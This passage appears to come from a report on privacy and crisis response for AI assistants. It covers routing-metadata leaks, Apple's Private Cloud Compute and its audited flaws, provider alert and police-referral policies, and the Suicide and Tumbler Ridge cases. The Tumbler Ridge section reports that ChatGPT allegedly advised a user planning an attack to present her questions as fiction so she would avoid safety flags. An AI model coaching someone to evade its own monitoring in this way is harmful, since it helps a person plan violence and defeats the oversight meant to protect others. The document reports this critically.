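A related defence equalises total use of the strong model across users rather than across categories, so that everyone's bill looks the same. The strictest version in the study sends exactly one of every two requests to the strong model. This hid each user's total, but the log of routing decisions still leaked information because the first decision in each pair depended on the content. A post hoc attack using only those first decisions reached an AUC of 0.73. The harm to safety would be worse than the leak, since a person who sent two crisis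 messages in a row could get the strong model for only one of them.

**Random flips.** *AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes that the device sometimes reverse the router's decision at random. This applies randomised response, the method PRISM uses to replace names, to the choice between local and cloud. With two options, the device follows the router with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), where ε is again the privacy budget. If it flips a quarter of decisions, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

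The likelihood ratio from one decision then can't exceed 3, however good the router is. Gaikwad also proves that a router without randomness can satisfy this kind of guarantee for a finite ε only if it makes the same decision for all requests that differ only in one private detail. In this position paper, Gaikwad tests the system only in simulations, with no real language models or users.

Randomizing the routing leaves a quarter of the crises the phone detects with the weaker model. In the example, the phone detects 90 of every 100 crises and keeps 22 or 23 of those local, while chance sends 2 or 3 of the undetected ones to the cloud. Randomizing also exposes many more harmless requests to the cloud. Few people would accept a safety feature that leaves one detected crisis in four with the weaker model to protect the others' privacy.

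Repeated observations also weaken the protection. In the preprint's exploratory results on medical requests, an equivalent amount of randomness reduced the AUC over 20 requests only from 0.72 to 0.69. The device could reuse one random decision for each person to stop an observer from averaging out the noise, but some people would then never get the stronger model when they needed it.

A provider could add the noise to the log instead of the route. Every request would still go to the right model, and an administrator who read the log could not be sure which model had answered. But the bills would no longer match individual requests, and the log would also have to hide the difference in cost. A network observer would still see the real route.

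**Decoys.** A phone can add fake escalations while still sending every real one to the stronger model. Suppose that, for 30 per cent of the requests it answers locally, it also sends the cloud a fake request and discards the reply. The phone then appears to escalate 33.5 per cent of harmless requests, because it escalates 5 per cent for real and sends decoys for 30 per cent of the other 95. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 2.7 (0.90 / 0.335), or 2.8 if decoys also accompany the crises that the detector misses.

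The calculation holds only if the observer can't tell decoys from real requests. The decoys would need similar sizes, timings and replies, and the same entries in any log the observer can read. A real crisis may also lead to a long conversation. If the adult exchanged 20 messages with the cloud model at one in the morning, single decoys scattered through the week would not hide them, so the phone would have to imitate whole conversations.

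A decoy should contain invented text, because sending the user's message would expose it. If the invented text looked like a disclosure, the server's guard model might raise an alarm about someone who was fine. The phone could mark decoys inside the encrypted request so that the server ignored these alarms, but the provider would then know which requests were real. Decoys therefore protect better against a network observer or an outside administrator than against the provider.

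Decoys would also use a lot of battery, mobile data and server time. In the example, 10,000 requests lead to 585 real escalations and about 2,800 decoys, nearly five for each real one. If an assistant has a daily limit on server requests, the provider would have to exempt decoys, or they could use up the allowance before someone needed it. Sending decoys for only 10 per cent of local requests would use a third as many resources but leave a likelihood ratio of 6.2.

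*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* mentions work by Peng and colleagues that uses a limited number of decoy calls to hide which AI agents a system contacts. None of the preprint's own tests used decoys. For a crisis router, decoys look better than random flips because they mainly add computation rather than withhold help, but someone would need to test whether an observer could recognise the decoys over a long conversation.

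**One route for everything.** If a phone sends every request to the cloud, its choice of route reveals nothing, and it no longer depends on its own detector. The network observer can still look for clues to the subject in the traffic, so this option also needs padding. Its main drawback is that privacy depends entirely on what the cloud does with every message.

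## Is Apple's Private Cloud Compute as private as the device?

If the phone sent everything to PCC, the night-time message would reach a server. Apple says nobody can read it there, including its own staff.

Encryption alone can't make Private Cloud Compute (PCC) as private as the device. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of the design, explains that a large model needs unencrypted access to a request to answer it. PCC therefore tries to restrict what the server can do with the text.

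### One message, there and back

The phone gets permission to use PCC before the user writes anything. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works and tests it by reverse-engineering Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone. An identity service confirms that the device is eligible and issues a long-lived token. The phone shows this token to a second service and gets a batch of one-time tokens to use for requests. Both services use blind signatures, a method of signing a token without seeing it. Apple can later verify its signature, but it can't tell which device received the token.

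When the adult sends the message, the phone contacts a load balancer, which spreads work across servers. The load balancer returns a group of servers, or nodes, that are probably free to handle it. It has information about which model the request needs but none that identifies the user.

The phone then checks each node's attestation. A node's hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it is running, and changing the software changes the fingerprint. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public log of the software Apple has released. It also checks a certificate showing that the node passed Apple's hardware inspection, and it sends nothing to a node that fails either check.

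Next, the phone encrypts the message so that only the approved nodes can open it. It sends the message through a relay run by another company, which can see the phone's network address but can't read the message. The relay forwards the message without the address to Apple's gateway, which checks the one-time token and passes the message, still encrypted, to a node.

The node decrypts the message, and one of the AFM 3 models generates a reply. For a few seconds, the node's memory holds the employer's name, the psychiatrist's name and the earlier suicide attempt unencrypted. The node then returns the reply and deletes the request. In case any text survives, the node regularly recycles the areas of memory that handle requests. Its security chip also generates a new random key for the node's storage at every restart, making anything left there unreadable.

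The current system is more complicated than the 2024 design. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes a July 2026 revision of Apple's PCC Security Guide. The revised contents list includes a "Multi-Turn Agent", which keeps a connection open during a conversation and holds "bounded cross-request state", so part of a conversation may stay on a server between messages. Nodes can also check each other's attestations on the phone's behalf, so the phone may not directly check every machine that handles a request.

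### Five requirements and the attacks behind them

Apple set five requirements for PCC, and each responds to a way in which an ordinary cloud service can expose data.

Stateless computation protects against anyone who might obtain a stored copy, such as a hacker or a lawyer with a court order. A node may use the request only to answer it, and may not keep it afterwards, even in a log for fixing faults. The order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats would have found no conversations to preserve on a server that worked this way. (The same rule limits what anyone can do for a user in danger.)

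A company can also break its promises by accident. Apple gives the example of a load balancer that decrypts traffic and, during troubleshooting, records thousands of requests. The second requirement, enforceable guarantees, means the technology itself must prevent this. PCC's load balancers have no keys to decrypt requests, and its nodes run only code that Apple has signed.

The third requirement, no privileged runtime access, restricts administrators. Most cloud services give some staff emergency access to live servers, and criminals try to steal those employees' passwords. PCC nodes have no general logging system and no remote shell, which administrators normally use to run commands on a distant machine. Only operational data that Apple specified in advance can leave a node.

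Non-targetability protects someone whom an attacker has singled out. In an ordinary service, one compromised server may hold a password to the whole database, and so to any user's records. Apple designed PCC so that even a skilled attacker who breaks into a node should not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to it. The anonymous tokens and the relay help by hiding the sender's identity from the load balancer, which therefore can't use it to choose a node.

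Suppose, with invented figures, that PCC has 10,000 nodes, the phone encrypts each request for 50 of them, and an attacker controls one. The attacker could then decrypt at most 0.5 per cent of requests. The chance of decrypting at least one message rises to about 10 per cent in a conversation of 20 messages, if each is encrypted for a fresh group of nodes. That one request might contain most of the conversation, because a phone using a server without memory has to resend the earlier messages each time. A single connection to one group of nodes would keep the chance at 0.5 per cent, but would expose the whole conversation if the attacker's node handled it. The Multi-Turn Agent's persistent connection may therefore help privacy as well as harm it.

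The fifth requirement, verifiable transparency, protects users from Apple itself. A company could show researchers a program that protects privacy and then run a different one. Apple publishes the software for its nodes, and phones send data only to nodes whose software fingerprint is in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without detection. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a fingerprint to publish the matching software, so a version that secretly kept messages could run for weeks before outsiders could examine it. Its log entry would remain as permanent evidence.

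### The move to Google's machines

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that Google Cloud would host the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using tools on the user's behalf. Apple still runs its own nodes, and InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* calls the change "an expansion, not a migration". If Apple's system measures difficulty by length or the need for tools, the night-time message would probably stay on Apple's hardware.

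On Google Cloud, the machine's owner is one of the parties Apple has to keep out. Confidential computing is meant to do this. The processor creates an isolated area, often called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts its memory so that other software on the machine can't read it. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside, which a remote user can check.

PCC on Google Cloud combines three vendors' products. Intel's TDX isolates a whole virtual machine on the main processor. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the protection to the graphics processors that run the model and encrypts data as it moves between components. Google's Titan chip adds another hardware-based way to check that the machine is genuine.

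Apple says it also applies its rules on transparency and administrator access to software outside the isolated area, including the host machine's operating system, because that software can sometimes infer secrets from the timing or pattern of a computation. It keeps the keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, and another isolated process handles incoming network data first.

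The hardware ledger is a permanent list of every Google machine in the PCC fleet. It should stop an attacker who buys a similar server and extracts its keys from passing it off as part of PCC. For any component that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from different companies. A root of trust is the piece of hardware that the whole check depends on. If an attacker could forge Intel's signature, the phone would still reject the machine unless the attacker could also forge the other company's.

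InfoQ quotes systems architect Jonathan Sandhu asking what happens if a government orders Google to help. Google should have no stored messages to hand over. To capture new ones, it would have to attack the hardware or change the software, and Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. A government might try to compel Apple to approve an altered version, but its fingerprint would then appear in the public log.

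Apple announced PCC on Google Cloud before it was finished, saying the system would move gradually towards full protections during a summer preview. Apple also promised to publish all the software, update the Security Guide and let researchers access live nodes in a special research mode. Details of the guide and research programme were due later in 2026.

It is unclear how much of this has arrived. ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* page was still showing a version from mid-August after its last successful check on 21 October. The contents list it recorded has no heading on Google Cloud, NVIDIA or TDX, though a more general chapter could cover them. Without an update to the guide, outsiders don't know exactly what to test, though an update would not prove that the protections work.

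### What outsiders have checked

EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) is an audit of how Apple admits new nodes to PCC. Each node must pass five checks before it receives a certificate, and several people must approve the process. EY concluded that Apple's controls worked effectively from May 2025 to April 2026. This is good evidence that Apple inspects its hardware as it says, which matters because the phone relies on the nodes' certificates.

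The audit covers little else. EY gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, and its audit period ended before the Google announcement. EY also notes that some nodes are in buildings run by other companies, whose physical security it didn't examine. Apple therefore relied on other companies for some of PCC's physical protection even before Google became involved.

Dittmar and colleagues examined how the software handles requests and confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but found several differences in the details. The servers accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times. They also accepted tokens from a different Mac, and didn't check the signature on the long-lived token. These faults mainly weaken Apple's defences against people who overuse the service, and don't reveal what anyone wrote.

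Another finding has more to do with privacy. A node that receives a one-time token, the long-lived token it belongs to, and the random number connecting them can link requests from the same device. Apple gives all three only to the node that processes the request, which can read the text anyway. But a compromised node that received both the night-time message and an email summary containing the adult's name could connect the two. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

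Outsiders can't easily confirm that the server deletes a message. Dittmar and colleagues repeated some requests over several months and found no sign that earlier requests influenced later answers. This is consistent with deletion but doesn't prove it, because a server could store a message and never use it in an answer. The published software is stronger evidence, but it is also hard to check. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and researchers can't rebuild the programs from it to confirm that they match. Instead, they have to study the finished programs to work out what they do.

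In 2026, Apple fixed a flaw in the first program that runs when a node starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the program unpacked archives of system software without checking the file names inside them. An attacker could use a name that pointed outside the intended folder to write files almost anywhere on the node with full administrative rights. A function that should have validated the archive's settings was empty in the published code, and the check on the archive's fingerprint was optional.

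The researcher who found the bug used it to send a node's telemetry, or operational data, to his own server from the virtual test environment Apple provides. Apple paid him $150,000. Telemetry doesn't necessarily include users' messages, but Apple had set strict limits on it to prevent sensitive data from leaking that way. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), Apple says an attacker "in a privileged network position" might have been able to leak sensitive information. An ordinary criminal on the internet would not normally have that kind of network access.

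According to SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, attestation covered the installed software but not the settings files that this program wrote. If so, a phone would have received the correct fingerprint from a node with malicious settings and sent its request there. Attestation can show which program is running, but not that the program is free of bugs or that every file it reads is safe.

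### Can someone with a screwdriver get in?

Confidential computing is much weaker against people who can open the machine. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes TEE.fail, an attack that became public in October 2025. The attacker must take over the core of the machine's operating system and place a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. The attack takes three minutes, and afterwards nobody can trust the protections from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA on that machine.

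TEE.fail is relevant to PCC on Google Cloud, which uses both TDX and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, but it does not apply directly to PCC on Apple's chips, which use neither. Apple's chips could still be vulnerable to physical attack, and in its 2024 design, Apple assumed that a well-equipped attacker might extract data from a node while it is processing a request.

Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for their products' protections. But NVIDIA says that with its technology, "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. That claim is too strong if "no one" includes someone who can install hardware inside the server.

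Several of the protections described in Apple's June announcement would make an attack like TEE.fail harder, though the announcement doesn't mention it by name. The attacker would need access to a listed machine in a Google data centre, because keys from any other machine should fail the ledger check. Taking over the operating system would also be difficult if Apple controls and checks it as strictly as it says. A successful attacker would still receive only the requests that happened to reach that machine.

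It is harder to judge how much the two roots of trust would help, because Apple hasn't said which companies vouch for which components. TEE.fail defeats Intel's and NVIDIA's protections together, so an attacker might overcome both roots if Apple relied on that pair. If Google's Titan chip is one of the two, the attacker would have to get past it as well. The ledger might not help either if somebody added a device to a listed machine without replacing any of its parts.

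All this makes a physical attack on PCC a poor way to find out what one person wrote. An employer who wanted to read the night-time message would have far more success looking at the adult's phone. A government or a dishonest data-centre worker might still collect a random sample of messages, some of which could contain disclosures.

### Compared with the phone

A user who keeps everything on an iPhone still has to trust Apple's software and chips. A user of PCC also has to trust the software on the nodes, the people who inspect and house the machines, and the relay operator. When PCC runs on Google Cloud, the user also has to trust Google, Intel and NVIDIA. The table compares what different observers could learn about a disclosure if every part works as Apple describes.

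| Observer | If the phone answers | If PCC answers | What the protection in PCC depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's staff | Nothing | Approximate size, time taken and features used | Node software that does what Apple says |
| The company that houses the server | Nothing | That the machine is busy | Hardware isolation and physical inspections |
| The relay operator | Nothing | The phone's network address, and when it sent something | Apple and the operator not combining their records |
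| Whoever runs the Wi-Fi | Nothing | That the phone contacted the relay, and roughly how much it sent | Encryption, which hides only the text |
| A court or the police | Whatever is on the phone | Whatever is on the phone | The node having deleted the message |
| Someone who can unlock the phone | The saved history | The same saved history | PCC offers no protection here |

PCC is not quite as private as the device, which does better in four of the table's six rows. In most of those four, the difference is only metadata. A dedicated crisis model would make that metadata more revealing, because Apple's load balancers can identify which model a request needs, though not who sent it.

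The difference in privacy grows if something fails, because a bug in PCC's software could expose messages from a great many users at once, while a bug in the phone's software may expose the people whose phones an attacker can reach. Outsiders can also examine a running phone directly. For Apple's own PCC nodes, they examine the published software in a simulation and rely on attestation to confirm that the real servers run the same software.

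For the adult writing at night, PCC's remaining risks seem small compared with those of an ordinary cloud service, and probably also compared with the risk from the history on the phone. The earlier illustration, in which a private cloud reduced the harm from exposure to a tenth, is therefore plausible, but no audit or experiment supports that figure. For the woman whose husband searches her phone, choosing between the on-device model and PCC makes almost no difference.

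People who disagree with this assessment have little control over whether their requests go to PCC. In the versions that Dittmar and colleagues tested, the device gave no notice before using PCC and had no setting to use only local models. It rewrote text locally but sent text to PCC to be summarized, so it was hard to guess which requests would leave the device. Those tests predate Siri AI and the move to Google Cloud. Apple keeps a record on the device of what was sent to PCC, but checking it afterwards doesn't let a user withdraw a request.

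### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on Google's own processors. It also aims to give users the cloud's computing power with the privacy of the phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* says an external auditor validated the design, and promises further transparency and attestation that would let outsiders verify more of it.

That auditor was NCC Group, a security company that Google hired. Its *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the overall architecture, then of selected components, including the encryption and attestation between the front-end services and the part that runs the models. This gives some assurance about those components, but a review of selected parts at one time can't show what Google's servers are running today.

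Outside researchers can examine Apple's system more easily than Google's Private AI Compute. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative to both, describes Private AI Compute's guarantees as difficult to verify because Google publishes neither the source code nor a finished program to inspect. If Google's software had a bug like the one in PCC's start-up program, an independent researcher would be much less likely to find it.

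WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in 2025 for features such as message summaries, is closer to Apple's design. Meta says it uses confidential virtual machines, attestation and a relay run by another company, and that it doesn't allow messages to be kept after processing. Private Processing relies on confidential-computing hardware from outside chipmakers, so, like PCC on Google Cloud, it is exposed to attacks like TEE.fail.

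Private AI Compute may also soon differ from PCC by keeping a memory on the server. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google intends to add this memory so that an assistant can continue across a person's devices. The memory could help the assistant connect a disclosure with warning signs from earlier conversations. But the disclosure would then remain on a server after the reply, and its privacy would depend on who could unlock the memory.

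## Can a cloud that keeps no records intervene in a crisis?

A PCC node deletes the night-time message after answering it, so nobody at Apple can later read it, identify the sender or check on them. Providers that keep conversations and let staff read them can do more when they detect danger.

The most common response is to show crisis resources. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compared the public policies of six AI companies for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. As of February 2026, most of the six directed users in danger to helplines. Anthropic had a classifier that triggered a crisis banner, and ChatGPT also suggested calming exercises. Google's policy was for Gemini to show crisis information without continuing the conversation. Some companies might send an imminent threat of self-harm to human reviewers, but Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that reported self-harm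 to the police or put the user directly in touch with a person.

### OpenAI's rules since August 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban an account, and if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might tell the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations*, found it bizarre to mention privacy in a post that also disclosed the monitoring. But the monitoring is compatible with the self-harm policy, because a police visit exposes far more than a reviewer's reading does.

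Parental controls followed that September. If OpenAI's software and reviewers see possible signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, a parent with a linked account may get an alert, but not the conversation. OpenAI changed its rule on notifying the police in April 2026. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that the company notifies them when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, whereas before it had said only that it might. The company also called its criteria "flexible", because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack.

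In May 2026, OpenAI let adults choose a contact to receive alerts about self-harm, and announced the safety summaries that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. Since July, it has also notified parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). In August, the company said it was adding alerts about eating disorders. At the end of October, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that the user's account might be paused if this happened repeatedly. OpenAI counted more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026.

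The latest changes concern child abuse. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that ChatGPT will lock users out for 24 hours if they seek sexual material involving children, and that OpenAI may report repeat offenders to the police. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses child sexual abuse. None of these announcements extended referrals to the police to cases of self-harm.

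### Do the alerts reach anyone?

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how alerts work for adults. The user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first. Reviewers then assess the situation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, with a link to advice but no transcript, so the contact learns much less than OpenAI's staff do.

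OpenAI told NPR (2026) that adoption of this feature was good but gave no figures, so it is unclear how many people have turned it on. When NPR looked for the feature in September, a new user saw no mention of it while signing up, and ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations, which would be a serious gap if a phone assistant copied the design.

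Alerts to parents may be unreliable too. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) posed as teenagers and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. None of these accounts triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations did, which suggested to the institute that the system relies on accumulated history. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. That could also explain why only the older accounts produced alerts. If the institute is right, a server that keeps no records could not send such an alert on its own.

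Google may be preparing something similar. In November, Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found unreleased text in Google's Android app telling children that Gemini will notify a parent if it detects chats about hurting themselves. Google does not appear to have launched these alerts by early December. *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*, its December announcement of an assistant for parents, doesn't mention them.

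### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked in health policy, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had moved in with her parents, who knew she was depressed and were trying to help. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had instructed ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry.

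When she wrote about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT encouraged her to see a professional, make a safety plan and contact 988, the US crisis line. Nobody knows whether she contacted 988. Axios contrasts ChatGPT, which alerted no one, with human therapists, who have a duty to report that a patient is in danger. But she was also seeing a therapist, who could not report her suicidal thoughts because she had never mentioned them.

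Her case shows that a chatbot can receive the only explicit warning, even when caring and knowledgeable people are close by. An alert would have had a good chance of reaching someone ready to act. But her case can't show that an alert would have saved her, or that she would have written so openly if she had expected her parents to find out. She might also have declined to name a contact.

Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress, and that she might be alive. That is possible, but she might also have told nobody. We can't tell from one death which is more likely. Cases like hers also get more attention than cases where someone confided in a chatbot and recovered, so news reports are a poor guide to how often each happens.

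### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at OpenAI had seen a warning. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, which draws on reporting by the magazine Mother Jones, OpenAI banned the shooter's account for discussing an attack on a real shopping mall. She then used a second account, on which ChatGPT allegedly advised her to avoid further flags by presenting her questions as fiction. RMF24's *ChatGPT pomagał nastolatce w planowaniu masakry. Wstrząsające kulisy tragedii w Kanadzie* reports that employees considered telling the police, but decided that the threat did not point to an attack in the near future. (RMF24, a Polish broadcaster, says OpenAI closed the first account only after the shooting. The Canadian version fits better with her getting advice on how not to be caught again.)

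The dispute is about how specific and how close a threat must be before a provider calls the police. The employees' reasoning resembles the August 2025 rule, which required an imminent threat. Under the April 2026 criteria, a threat without a date can still qualify for referral. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly apologised for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The company is now in direct contact with the Canadian police's cybercrime centre, but the office of Canada's AI minister said in September that it was too early to call the company's changes sufficient. In November, CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) quoted British Columbia's departing attorney general saying technology companies had regulated themselves for too long.

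In hindsight, someone clearly should have called the police. A lower threshold for doing so would catch more attackers, but it would also send the police to more people who were angry, joking or writing a novel. To choose a threshold sensibly, a provider needs to know how many users write similar things and never hurt anyone. The count of 200 referrals doesn't help, because it doesn't show how many concerned a real danger. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, might provide more useful figures.

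### How intervention can hurt the person it is meant to help

Someone can be at high risk of suicide without being about to die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. The others may still need help, so offering them support can still be useful. A police visit is harder to justify at those odds, especially since a classifier would also flag people who were never at high risk.

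Police visits and involuntary hospital stays can themselves cause harm. People with experience of suicidal crises, and others whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted, told them that emergency intervention is often fraught, particularly for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear being held in hospital. Al-Sibai claims that police welfare checks often leave the person worse off because most officers lack mental health training, but gives no figures. These accounts are good evidence that the harm happens, but they don't show how often it happens or how often a visit saves a life.

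Fear of intervention can also keep people from speaking up. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people don't disclose suicidal thoughts because they want to avoid involuntary hospitalisation. Schenck wonders whether Google's notice to children about parent alerts would stop teenagers from confiding in Gemini. Omitting the notice would probably be worse, since a teenager who first heard about the alerts from an upset parent would have good reason to distrust the next service too.

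Saltz and Leibowicz warn that even ending a conversation may amount to abandoning someone in a crisis. OpenAI's plan to end chats about violence carries this risk, because some of the people in those chats may also be suicidal.

### What still works without records or staff access?

A stateless server can't keep a message, but it can return a guard model's verdict with the answer, and the phone can act on that verdict. The table shows which measures would still work on a server like PCC's, where staff can't read requests or tell who sent them.

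| Measure | Does it still work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis advice in the reply | Yes | The model needs only the current conversation |
| Guard model | Yes | It returns its verdict to the phone and keeps nothing |
| Ending a chat | Yes | The verdict can trigger this |
| Pausing or banning an account | Only if the phone enforces it | The server doesn't know whose message it is reading |
| Human review | No | Staff have no way to read the message |
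| Alert to a parent or chosen contact | Only if the phone sends it | The server knows neither the user nor the contact |
| Police referral | No | Nobody at the provider can assess the threat or identify the writer |
| Detection across sessions | Only if the phone supplies the history | The server has nothing left to compare |
| Later investigation | Only from the phone | The server has no copy |

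Letting the server copy flagged messages to staff would restore human review, but every user would lose some protection, because a bug or a change of policy could send other messages out the same way. It is safer to let the phone act, since it already stores the conversation and its user's identity.

Any later investigation also depends on the history stored on the phone. Rottenberg's friend found her conversations on a laptop, and a grieving family or a court could similarly use a history kept on the device. But the user can delete that history, and someone planning violence has a reason to do so.

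### Four ways to act from the phone

The phone could store a short summary of the user's risk history and attach it to later requests, so that the server could use it and then delete it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company's own safety summaries improved safe responses by 39 per cent in self-harm cases spread over several chats. OpenAI ran the tests itself and doesn't give the starting rate. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes.

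If the phone attached the summary to every request, it would disclose to the server that the user was suicidal last week even when they only wanted a recipe. The phone could attach it only to messages that its guard model flags, but this would miss requests that look harmless without the history, which the summary is meant to catch. A better design would compare each new message with the summary on the phone and escalate both if the combination is worrying, though this again relies on the small model to detect the risk. Anyone who can unlock or seize the phone could also read the summary.

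**The phone could alert a chosen contact.** As with Trusted Contact, the user would name someone in advance, and that person would have to accept. When the guard model flagged a conversation, the phone would tell the user, wait a few minutes and then send the contact a fixed message that included none of the conversation. This would require no server record or staff.

But nobody would check an alert before it went out. In the earlier illustration of a million conversations, two automatic checks left 855 real crises and about 500 false alarms, so 37 per cent of alerts would frighten a friend or relative for no reason. A cancel button would reduce the false alarms. If users cancelled 90 per cent of them but also half of the real alerts (invented figures), about 428 real alerts and 50 false ones would go out. About 90 per cent of alerts would then be real, but half of the people in danger would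 have cancelled theirs.

Human review would avoid some of this trade-off, but it would take a lot of labor. NPR estimates from OpenAI's figures that more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. If we assume, for illustration, ten minutes per person, reading their conversations would take about 5,600 full-time reviewers. OpenAI reduces the work by offering these alerts only to people who have named a contact or linked a parent's account.

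The contact would learn that the user may be suicidal, as would anyone who saw the message on the contact's screen. If the phone sent it as an ordinary text, the mobile operator could also read it. A separation or quarrel can make the contact the wrong person to alert, and in an abusive relationship the alert could reach the abuser. The phone should therefore prompt the user from time to time to confirm the contact.

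The phone could offer to start a call or chat with a crisis line, rather than only showing its number, and to pass on a short summary that the user could edit or refuse to send. When one provider connects a patient directly to another, clinicians call it a warm handoff. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which this worked significantly better than electronic referrals. An introduction by phone software is a weaker version, and the research doesn't show that it would work as well. But the summary would at least spare someone in distress from having to explain their situation twice.

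This option reveals the user's number or account to the crisis line, along with whatever is in the summary. The line may keep its own records and may also reuse them, as Crisis Text Line did in its dealings with Loris. Some lines call the police if they judge the danger imminent. The phone should tell users this before connecting them, even though some will then decline. Rottenberg already had the number for 988. A one-tap handover would have made it easier for her to reach a trained person, but she would still have had to choose to use it.

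**Aggregate safety statistics.** A provider that can't read conversations still needs to know whether its guard model works. Phones could report whether an alarm had gone off that week, and protect each answer with randomised response. Suppose every phone flips its answer a quarter of the time. If r is the true share of phones with an alarm, the share that report one is

0.75 × r + 0.25 × (1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5 × r.

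The provider subtracts 0.25 and doubles the result to estimate r, without knowing whether any particular phone told the truth. But crises are rare, so the error from the noise can be larger than r. If r is 0.15 per cent, reports from one million phones give an estimate with a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points. With 100 million phones, the margin falls to about 0.017 points, small enough for the provider to notice if a software update halved the number of alarms.

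Counts of this kind expose little about most people. They could expose more about people in a small group, such as the speakers of a rare language in one town, so the provider should publish no figures for groups below a minimum size. Their main weakness is that they include only alarms, so they omit any crisis the guard model missed. To find those crises, someone has to read conversations, as researchers studying Ash did with users who had agreed to share their data. A stateless provider could also ask for volunteers, though they may differ from people who tell no one.

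None of the four substitutes would have alerted anyone to the Tumbler Ridge shooter unless she had chosen a contact or asked for help. A phone could automatically report threats to the police, but that would be a reporting system like the one Apple abandoned for photos. A provider that promises nobody can read its users' messages has to accept that it will sometimes serve someone planning violence and be unable to warn anyone. It can still train its model to refuse to help with the plan, though according to Mother Jones, ChatGPT did not reliably refuse.

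## What does the law require when an assistant receives a disclosure?

OpenAI follows its own policy on police referrals because US law leaves most of these decisions to the company. So far, legislators have mainly required providers of certain chatbots to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis line. Other rules create duties to tell the authorities, protect the user's data or keep a record, and a provider can have one of these duties without the others.

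### Is a phone assistant a companion chatbot?

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. A system can meet this definition even if its maker designed or advertised it for something else. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. It also excludes stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

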